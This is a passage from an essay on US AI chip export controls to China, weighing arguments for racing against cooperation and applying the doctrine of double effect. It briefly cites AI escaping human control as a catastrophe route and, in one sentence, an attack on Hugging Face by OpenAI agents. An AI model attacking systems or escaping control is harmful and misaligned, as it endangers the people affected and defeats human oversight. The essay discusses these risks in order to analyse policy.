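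The study gives good evidence that suppliers lose money, but it doesn't show that they do less research. It found no significant fall in capital spending, on things such as buildings and equipment, and it didn't measure research spending. It also doesn't cover the broad AI chip rules that began in October 2022, which restrict a product throughout China rather than sales to named buyers. The estimates from company accounts may also be a little high, because they leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. The economists say that including these cases makes the results noisier but doesn't change them overall.

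The chip rules have cost Nvidia, the company with most to lose from them, billions of dollars. ITIF thought it unfair of the government to restrict the H20 in April 2025, since Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the earlier rules. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders that it no longer expected to need. It had first expected to lose $5.5 billion, the figure ITIF uses, but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter, for which it forecast total sales of about $45 billion.

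Fortune (2025) reported that by the autumn of 2025 Nvidia was selling essentially no data-centre chips to China. A year later it sold some H200s there, then stopped again. Its quarterly revenue still doubled over that year, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make.

Lost Chinese sales don't seem to have left Nvidia short of money for research either. In the quarter of the H20 charge, it spent $4.0 billion on research and development and $14.1 billion on buying back shares. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Nvidia might have put extra revenue from China into research, but it could already have afforded to spend much more on research. ITIF's argument may apply better to smaller suppliers, or when demand for chips is weaker.

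The cost of the November 2026 rule on remote access is less certain. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would lose no revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, sales to Chinese customers add little to American research while the shortage lasts, since Nvidia can sell the same production capacity to someone else.

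### Keeping Chinese developers dependent

The dependence argument is about software as much as chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform that runs only on Nvidia hardware. A lab that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite code, retrain staff and do without many of the tools that other developers have built for CUDA. Each lab that stays with Nvidia gives other programmers another reason to write for Nvidia's chips. According to Tech Edition (2025), Huang argued that year that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that the platform that won there would win worldwide. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese lab's free model will probably want Nvidia chips if the model was built on them, but may buy from Huawei if it was built on Huawei's.

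Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, was blunter in July 2025, when he explained the decision to resume H20 sales by saying that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. Dependence brings in money and lets American companies set technical standards. It also lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply, which gives Beijing a reason to avoid becoming dependent.

Chinese labs still want American chips, and Nvidia and AMD applied to sell far more H200-class chips than BIS approved. But Beijing decides whether the labs can import them. The Vanguard USA, relaying Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, Beijing restricted the chips to reduce its dependence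 on American technology. Washington can't keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing refuses them, and ITIF itself says that Beijing wants its chip industry to reach at least 70 percent self-sufficiency by the end of the decade. Whether American controls have made Beijing hurry is a separate question.

The argument works better for countries other than China. India or Brazil has less reason to avoid American chips, and selling to their companies doesn't supply Chinese labs unless someone smuggles the chips or rents them out. ITIF objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule because it would have limited what about 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, could buy and might have driven them towards Chinese suppliers. The US government accepts part of this reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promised to promote the use of American technology around the world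 when it announced the remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Yet the rule's licence requirements for friendly countries could make American chips harder to sell there.

### What users would lose

Chinese labs have few advanced chips to sell to Americans, but they give away models that Americans use. Within about ten days of DeepSeek releasing R1, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their cloud customers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world". In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released its own version, retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

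American companies have since built Chinese models into their own products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. These examples show that companies with access to American models sometimes prefer Chinese ones, but not how much American business as a whole depends on Chinese AI.

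An open model has advantages besides its price. A company can run it on its own computers, so customers' data never goes to the model's developer. The company can also retrain it for a particular job, and the developer can't later withdraw the copy or raise its price. A small company that can't afford to train a model can start from one that cost someone else millions of dollars.

Americans could keep using these models under chip controls, which don't forbid the use of Chinese AI or disable copies already downloaded. But users would lose some of the better models that Chinese labs would otherwise have released later. They might also pay more for American ones, since a company with fewer competitors has less reason to cut prices. After R1 appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. In August 2025 OpenAI published the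 weights of two language models, its first since 2019, though it may have had reasons other than Chinese competition. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of what that competition is worth to users.

Part of this benefit may come at American developers' expense, if Chinese labs distil American models without permission and give away the result. That is a reason to act against distillation, but a much weaker reason to deny chips to labs that did their own work.

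### The chip still trains the rival's model

People who favour controls can accept most of this evidence and still object to the sales, because however Nvidia spends the money, the buyer gets a chip that can train a model to compete with American ones. The H200-class chips that BIS had approved for Chinese-linked companies by May 2026 amount to more than 17 times DeepSeek's reported stock at the start of 2025, and H200s are better than many of the chips in that stock. Most of the approved chips may never arrive, but if they did, they could transform what Chinese labs can train. Nvidia, meanwhile, has earned only a small share of its revenue from the H200s it has sold in China.

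Some evidence suggests that Chinese labs use American chips in this way. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The finding shows that the controls fail to keep out some chips, but also that labs value these chips enough to get around the law.

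ITIF overstates the H20's computing power when it describes the chip as comparable to the H100. On the measure BIS uses, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, so it is much less useful for training, though its large memory makes it good at running existing models. If the two chips were comparable, that would be a reason to restrict the H20, because it would give China the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold.

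The objection is strongest when the buyer has no good alternative, because the sale would then make a real difference to what the buyer could build. If a Chinese lab could buy an equally good chip from Huawei, refusing to sell it Nvidia chips would cost America money and barely slow the lab.

The two sides also want to lead in different things. Huang would consider it a success if every Chinese lab used Nvidia chips, even if their models became as good as America's. Amodei would consider that close to the worst outcome. Selling chips to companies that build competing models can help a country sell the most chips while making it harder to keep the best models, yet ITIF and Brookings write about "AI leadership" as though the two goals went together.

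### Speeding up has a cost too

Supporters of this position would hinder China much less, but they still want America to win. Brookings wants America to "outrun" its competitors, and ITIF wants it to achieve "AI dominance". Developing AI faster may be fairer than hindering a rival, but it can still be reckless, and neither article discusses whether very powerful AI might be dangerous to the country that builds it.

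A country that keeps selling chips to its rival should expect a closer race, unless its own labs gain more from the revenue than the rival's gain from the chips. It can then stay ahead only by speeding up, which leaves less time to test each model before releasing the next. Altman's promise to bring releases forward after R1 is a small example. Doing so gave users new models sooner, but someone worried about safety would want OpenAI to do the opposite in response to a competitor. If "innovation-friendly" regulation means fewer required tests, it would remove one of the few things that could make companies wait.

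Some kinds of acceleration avoid this risk. A government could train more engineers, help hospitals and schools use existing models, or pay for research on making AI reliable. These measures could help the economy a good deal without bringing the most dangerous systems any closer. But paying for larger data centres so that labs can train stronger models sooner does bring those systems closer, and if China does the same in response, both countries will have less time to prepare and neither will be further ahead.

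## The case for cooperating instead of racing

When two countries speed up and neither gets ahead, both would have done better by holding back. People who favour cooperation start from this idea, which doesn't require a high opinion of China's government. The academic arguments below would apply even to a government that cared only about its own country.

### Three steps against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a powerful country should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. They define a country as racing if its decisions about AI are aimed mainly at building AGI first. Such a country has reason to slow its competitors and to avoid slowing itself down. For most of the argument, they grant that AGI may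 come soon and that losing the race to an authoritarian state would be terrible.

Their first step is that racing costs more than its advocates admit. They list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems could escape human control.
- A government or small group could use obedient AI to seize power.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
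- A series of smaller shocks could add up until society breaks down.
- People could hand over more and more decisions to machines because anyone who refused would fall behind.

Learning to make AI do what its makers intend would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take years to build. Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. If AI could locate a rival's submarines and missiles, a country might be tempted to strike first, and a country that feared such a strike might keep its own weapons ready to launch immediately.

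Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less at every stage. Safety tests also lose most of their value in a race, because a developer who finds a model dangerous may not feel free to stop.

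The second step in the argument is that winning the race yields less than people expect. A small lead may not let one country dominate another, and the rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead grew. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, its makers might lose control of it, and no country would win.

The third step is that countries can get most of what they want from racing, above all protection from a dominant rival, by cooperating. They could agree on safety tests, jointly research ways to prevent misuse, or all hold off on building AGI until it was safer. The payoffs below show how each step changes a country's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the numbers up as an illustration, and only their ranking matters.

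| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the costs | With a smaller prize | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Including the harms of a race makes racing worse for everyone, but it doesn't change either country's decision, because 1 still beats 0. Even with a smaller prize, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. The last column is the only one where a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The case for cooperating therefore depends almost entirely on the benefits of cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that estimating how likely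 cooperation is lies outside their paper. They allow in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, so they could have argued more boldly that if a race made extinction likely enough, a country should hold back even when its rival didn't.

They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, and they deny that anyone has that certainty. In mid-2025 they saw little government money going into the most advanced AI, staff still moving between labs and countries, and many leading models free to download. They also thought that if America raced, it might provoke China to do the same. Some of this evidence is weaker now, since both governments have moved to restrict foreign access to their best models.

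They also conclude that cooperation is worth pursuing now, but they are unsure whether deterrence is. They discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which each country would threaten to sabotage any project that aimed at superintelligence, covertly at first and with missiles as a last resort. This might delay such projects for a while. But sabotage wouldn't stop improvements in chips and training methods, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project might bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war.

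Most of their argument is about the dangers of going too fast, so it is a stronger objection to Brookings and ITIF than to Amodei, who now wants American companies to slow down. An opponent of racing can still object that Chinese leaders will see chip controls as proof of a race and speed up, but that harm would come from China's reaction and could happen even if American labs cut no corners.

### From DeepSeek to a joint laboratory

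After DeepSeek released R1, many Americans thought their country had to race harder. Goldstein, who works on AI safety and philosophy, and Salib, a law professor, drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Running may be sensible for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Similarly, a country that has lost its lead is more likely to lose the AI race, so it has more reason to want a truce if losing could mean permanent domination or destruction.

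Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a larger lead in AI might bring ever larger rewards, especially if AI helps to build better AI, whereas the prize in a footrace is the same whatever the winning margin. They accept that a country already well ahead would then have reason to push on. Two evenly matched countries would not, because the first small gains are worth least and the opponent can match them.

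Amodei could accept all of this and still see chip controls as a way to bring America closer to the finish. Goldstein and Salib answer that a country about to lose for good may decide it is better to fight now than later, which makes a growing lead dangerous for the leader too. But this argument doesn't apply to every lead, and America's present lead of about half a year resembles neither of the two races they describe.

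In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament wouldn't work for AI. Two countries that agree to build fewer missiles can spend the savings on hospitals or housing, but if they agreed not to build advanced AI, they would give up new medicines as well as weapons. However, countries can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. A promise to share wouldn't be credible on its own, because either side could hand over its second-best model. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the United States and China build the world's best AI lab together.

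The lab would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would offer the highest pay to recruit the best researchers. Both governments would put their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of computing power. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two countries would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. The staff would train one base model and then adapt it into an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. The countries would divide the chips that run the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it. The United States would have to end its current chip controls.

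Goldstein and Salib consider whether either country would cheat. They argue that the most powerful models need very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and that inspectors needn't look at every lab as long as everyone can be confident that the joint lab is the best. They cite New START, under which America and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and checked on each other. They admit that the checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

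They don't discuss the risk of a secret project. Each country would receive the world's best model and half of the chips for running it. Many of the chips that run models can also train them, so either government could take the shared model to a secret site and improve it, using much less computing power than if it had started from nothing. If AI can now speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, even a modest project might pull ahead quickly. Inspectors would have to locate the large data centres and also check what the chips in ordinary-looking ones were doing.

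The lab would do more to prevent a sudden military advantage than to keep the two armed forces equal. If both countries had the same models on the same day, neither could win a war by getting the software first. But armies also need drones, missiles and factories to make them, so equal software might favour China, as Amodei feared in 2025.

The proposal also gives up on keeping powerful AI from a government that would use it against its own people, a goal that matters to many supporters of controls. Goldstein and Salib write that the "only cost" of peace on AI is losing the chance to rule the world. A Uyghur in Xinjiang might reasonably disagree, since the Chinese version of the model would go to the security agencies that already watch her.

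As of December 2026, neither government seems at all likely to agree to such a lab. Beijing wouldn't even let Meta buy Manus, a far smaller company.

### When a pause would serve both countries

A joint lab keeps AI development going, but countries could also cooperate by pausing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two countries would rather pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all economically useful work. It uses a mathematical model to argue that whether a country would gain by breaking a moratorium depends on how bad that country thinks a catastrophe would be. Critics of a moratorium say that each country would always gain by breaking it. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban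 on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it does win there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, and they acknowledge that such surveys are uncertain. A safe victory is worth 1. The result also depends on four other quantities:

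- the gap in ability between the two countries
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing
- the cost of catastrophe, *C*, measured against the value of a safe victory
- the technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes it harder for either side to be sure of winning

If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

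*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *r* is the risk from racing (0.15), and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The formula compares the better chance of victory a country would gain by racing with the extra risk of ruin. Racing is more tempting when the winner takes more and when the country would otherwise probably lose.

Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a contest where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). They race if both think catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good (*C* < 1.6). When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

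The threshold of 1.6 looks low for a disaster that might include human extinction, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loser still gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, the threshold falls to 0.8. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, it rises to 2.9. Officials who think a catastrophe is very unlikely would therefore need to fear it much more before they agreed to stop racing.

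The model's results also depend on the gap between the countries, which makes it relevant to chip controls, although the paper doesn't apply it to them. If both countries put *C* at 2 and nothing else changes, a mutual pause can hold only while the leader's chance of winning, if both paused, is below about 58 percent. Above that, the laggard would rather race, and the leader races too until its chance reaches about 85 percent. Beyond 85 percent, the leader slows down because it would still be more likely than not to win, while the laggard keeps racing. On these numbers, a policy that moderately widened America's lead could wreck an agreement that might otherwise have held. A policy that widened it enormously could lead America to slow down unilaterally, as Amodei hopes, though a reckless Chinese victory would remain possible.

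Two of the model's assumptions favor a moratorium: a pause removes all risk of catastrophe, and one country still gets superintelligence first, safely. A real moratorium might last for decades without making anyone sure that AI was safe, and governments might tire of it. The model also assumes that both countries have the same view of *C*. If leaders in Washington feared catastrophe and leaders in Beijing didn't, or the other way round, one side would race. Roussel and colleagues list further simplifications: there are only two countries, each makes a single choice, and politicians don't face elections. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

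The paper argues that fear of losing control of AI is growing, so a pause is becoming more plausible. Much of its evidence consists of open letters, surveys of Americans, and government measures from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked when he returned to office. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which came after the paper, is better evidence that the danger is real. But it hasn't persuaded Trump, and the paper contains little about how China's leaders see the danger.

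### What Beijing says

China's government says that it wants cooperation and that the controls are an attempt to hold China down. In May 2025 foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's chip and AI industries, and spoke of China's "right to development", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). In April 2026 his colleague Guo Jiakun called on the United States to stop "technological coercion" and do more for scientific cooperation, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Responding to Amodei's essay on pacing in September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*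 (2026).

China's commerce ministry speaks mostly for Chinese companies. In May 2025 its spokesperson said, "Tripping others won't make you run faster," almost the same words Brookings had used a few months earlier. On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, the ministry responded to American accusations about distillation. It accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It has also defended Moonshot in particular. An introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while insisting that distillation was common in both countries.

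In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the Chinese ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened countermeasures, but in the same statement asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. So the ministry did not make talks about AI conditional on lifting the restrictions.

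The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from state media, and neither ministry used it in these statements. Global Times applied it to Amodei's essay in an editorial arguing that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Two weeks earlier, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which often signals official thinking, posted that before talks Washington must prove its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also called for both governments to decide together which AI matters were real security threats and which were only competition.

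Part of the complaint in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* is plainly right. The editorial quotes Amodei's hope that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". That is containment of China's AI industry, and a government asked to cooperate by the people containing its industry will naturally wonder what it would get in return. But the editorial also accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance, when his essay said that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked for limits on American companies, which would be odd if he wanted only to hold China back.

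Beijing's principles would be more persuasive if it followed them. Its commerce ministry accuses Washington of abusing export controls, but it also licenses China's exports of rare earths and has drafted controls on Chinese AI models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which blames American policy for blocking shared safety rules, describes China's mineral bans as retaliation, but that doesn't explain why Beijing stopped the sale of Manus. China also has security fears similar to Anthropic's about a Chinese lab. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American AI could quickly find weaknesses in China's essential computer networks.

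### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose that America and China agree to stop at a certain level of AI, and a year later one of them is found to have secretly trained a stronger model. No court can make that country delete the model, and by then the country may be too strong to punish. This is why Amodei in 2025 expected little from treaties, and it is the best reason to prefer a lead to an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that the two countries want fundamentally different world orders. If so, they would remain rivals even if they fully trusted each other's safety tests.

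Roussel and colleagues answer that some agreements don't need an enforcer. If both governments fear catastrophe enough, neither gains by racing while the other pauses. This works only if each government knows that the other shares the fear. For a wide range of values in their model, a government that only suspects its rival of racing does better by racing too.

Goldstein and Salib try to make cooperation depend less on promises. A country that already has a copy of the best model loses little if its partner stops cooperating. But it could lose a lot if its partner had been secretly improving the model, so their approach depends on inspectors finding any rival project in time.

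Beijing's ministries appeal to the understandings between Xi and Trump and to the AI dialogue, but neither could force a great power to keep its word. If Chinese companies also accepted the audits that the CCTV-linked account demanded of American companies, each side would at least have something to check.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deal with enforcement most directly. They point out that rivals made agreements during the Cold War. They want inspections that catch cheating early and penalties large enough to deter it. They admit that few people have worked out what the penalties should be, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Withholding advanced chips would be an obvious sanction, but America can threaten it only if it is willing to sell China chips while the agreement holds.

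## Is slowing a competitor the means or only a side effect?

While Washington and Beijing argue about cooperation, American controls are already costing Chinese labs chips. A common defence is that nobody is out to hurt the labs. On this view, the controls protect American security, and the harm to a company such as DeepSeek is a regrettable side effect. Amodei's remark that he had no wish to target DeepSeek invites this reading. The blogger Cynthia Murrell mocked it in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), writing that hindering one of Anthropic's competitors was "just a side effect of this advice, right?" (She also put quotation marks around a line about competition and collaboration making the world better, as though Amodei had written it. It isn't in his essay.)

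### The doctrine of double effect

Many people think it worse to harm someone deliberately than to cause the same harm while aiming at something else. The doctrine of double effect is an attempt to state this precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he means to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. Philosophers now usually explain the doctrine with two bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Most people judge the terror bomber more harshly.

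In the version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is grave enough.

Secular versions are often less strict. Under these versions, causing harm as a means may be permissible, but it needs a better justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. Under plausible versions, people should also keep the harm small and look for less harmful alternatives.

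People misuse the doctrine of double effect when they treat "side effect" as an excuse in itself. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain can't defend herself by saying she only wanted to relieve the pain. So even if every harm from chip controls were a side effect, the US government would still have to show that the benefit was large enough to justify those harms.

### Imagining the harm away

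We can test whether a harm is a means by asking whether the plan would still succeed if the harm didn't happen. If all the civilians nearby are away on the night of the attack, the tactical bomber still destroys his target, but the terror bomber's plan fails.

If America withheld its chips and Chinese labs still built equally good models just as soon as they would have with them, the controls would have failed. A lead is a comparison between two countries, so withholding chips can lengthen it only by delaying the other country. In the earlier example, the six months added to the lead are the six months that the Chinese labs lose. Slowing the labs is therefore the means. This fits Amodei's own account, since he wanted to keep the chips from China because of the models it would build with them.

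Other losses are side effects. A patient in Chengdu may wait longer for a new drug, a physicist may never run a simulation she had planned, and a start-up that builds on Chinese models may earn less. None of these losses helps someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety. If an American company rented model time to the drug's developer, as Amodei once proposed, and the patient got the drug on time as a result, the lead would be just as long.

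Whether slowing a competitor is the means or a side effect depends on why a person wants the lead. An official who worries only about China's army would be satisfied, in principle, if DeepSeek built strong models that the army could never use. But it's hard to see how a lab could keep improving its models without its own government getting them, especially if it publishes its weights. In practice, then, her plan also works by slowing the lab. Someone who wants American companies to dominate the world market also needs Chinese companies to lose customers, so a Chinese start-up's lost income is part of how his plan works.

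A defender of the controls might try to describe the means more narrowly. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even a terror bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die, because his plan would work if the civilians only looked dead until their government surrendered. People who believe in double effect therefore have to say which harms are close enough to the means to count as part of it, which is known as the problem of closeness. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) recount Philippa Foot's story of explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to blow him up and then claim that his death was not part of their aim, but she admitted that it was hard to say where to draw the line.

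Describing the intention more narrowly doesn't make the slowing itself a side effect, because a chip shortage that slowed nobody would be useless to Washington. It might make the labs' resulting losses a side effect. A defender of the policy could say that she needs DeepSeek's engineers to fall behind but doesn't need them to lose money or prestige, just as a terror bomber needs civilians only to appear dead.

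### Using people and removing obstacles

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine to block this kind of excuse. He argued that it should cover anyone who harms people by deliberately involving them in a plan that works through their involvement. He called this direct agency. The agent needn't want the harm itself. A terror bomber's agency is direct because he wants his bombs to hit the civilians. Harm is indirect if the agent intends nothing for the victims, or if what he intends for them doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn thought direct harm needed a stronger justification than indirect harm, but he didn't think it was always wrong.

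By this standard, Washington harms Chinese labs directly. It deliberately leaves them short of chips, its plan depends on that shortage, and their staff lose money and achievements as a result. The harm to the patient in Chengdu is indirect because the plan doesn't involve her.

Quinn objected to direct harm because the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. This fits the terror bomber, but it is an odd description of someone fighting off an attacker. Quinn therefore distinguished "opportunistic" agency, which profits from the victim's presence, from "eliminative" agency, which removes an obstacle that the victim presents. One test is whether the agent would be worse off if the victim had never existed. A terror bomber would be, because he would have nobody to terrorise. America would probably have at least as long a lead if DeepSeek had never existed, so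 Washington is removing an obstacle when it denies DeepSeek chips.

This softens the verdict, but only a little. American officials aren't exploiting Chinese engineers as the terror bomber exploits civilians. But removing an obstacle can also be wrong, as when a man poisons his brother to inherit the whole farm. Self-defence is different because the attacker threatens somebody. Jonathan Quong used the distinction between exploiting people and removing them as obstacles to explain why a person may kill someone who threatens his life through no fault of their own, but may not kill a bystander to save himself. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) argues that the distinction isn't enough to explain this. The case for slowing a Chinese lab therefore depends heavily on whether its work adds to a danger. A lab that merely sells good models cheaply is an obstacle to its competitors but doesn't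 threaten anyone's safety.

Chip controls can also become opportunistic. If the US government withheld chips mainly to trade them for rare earths, it would be using Chinese labs' need for chips as leverage rather than treating the labs as obstacles. It would have nothing to trade if no Chinese lab wanted the chips.

### How much should intentions count?

Some philosophers doubt that these distinctions affect what people may do. Fischer and colleagues describe a bomb in a library, near some valuable books. In one version, we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her once the books are safe. In another, we carry it to the table where she is working and run, and it kills her there. By Quinn's definitions only the first harm is direct, so it should be harder to justify, yet the two seem equally bad.

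T. M. Scanlon makes a more general objection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that a bad intention can show what was wrong with a person's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. This view has an advantage when hundreds of people with different intentions make a policy together. Amodei wants time for safety, while Sacks wanted America to win. If permissibility depended on intentions, the same export ban could be right for one of them to support and wrong for the other.

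Judgements about intention may also be biased. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. An American official who approves of the controls will therefore tend to call the harm a side effect, while a Chinese spokesperson will call it deliberate suppression, and neither description is good evidence of how the policy works. Asking whether the plan would still succeed without the harm partly corrects for this bias, because the answer depends on the plan, not on whether anyone approves of it.

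Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, criticizes Quinn's justification for the doctrine. People can do permissible things, including things the doctrine is supposed to allow, for objectionable reasons. If such reasons made an act wrong, these acts would be wrong too. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a secular version of the doctrine, built on Quinn's, for cases in which someone has to suffer harm for a good to come about and no lesser harm would do.

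As McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Quinn saw that his definition also covered some ordinary competition and punishment, in which people deliberately set others back. To avoid condemning these, he held that intention makes an act worse only if the act would violate someone's right anyway. DeepSeek has a right not to have its data centre blown up, but it has no obvious right to buy chips from Nvidia, any more than a restaurant has a right to a competitor's recipes. So on Quinn's view, the fact that slowing DeepSeek is the means strengthens the case against sabotage but not the case against refusing to sell it chips.

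McMahan thinks this permits too much. He imagines a passer-by who finds an accident victim in need of first aid. Giving it would carry a small risk of infection, which she is willing to run until she notices his organ donor's card. She then lets him die because two friends of hers need transplants. On McMahan's account, the victim has no right to her help, but her reason for withholding it makes her conduct worse. He concludes that intended harm is open to a special objection unless something cancels that objection, such as the victim's consent, guilt or duty. For example, a court that summons a juror deliberately restricts her liberty, but she has a duty to serve. By McMahan's standard, a government that withholds chips to slow a lab still needs an excuse, though it has much less to excuse than the passer-by, who uses a man's death for her friends' benefit.

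### Fair and unfair ways to beat a competitor

McMahan suggests that implied consent may explain why people can permissibly harm one another in games and markets. Mill gave a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859). Anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but society does better if this doesn't deter people from trying. He concluded that disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of loss, and that society should step in only against fraud, treachery and force.

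Adam Smith made a similar distinction in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In the race for wealth and honours, a man may run as hard as he can, but if he jostles a competitor or throws him down, the spectators turn against him. Both men matter equally to them, so they can't share his reason for hurting the other.

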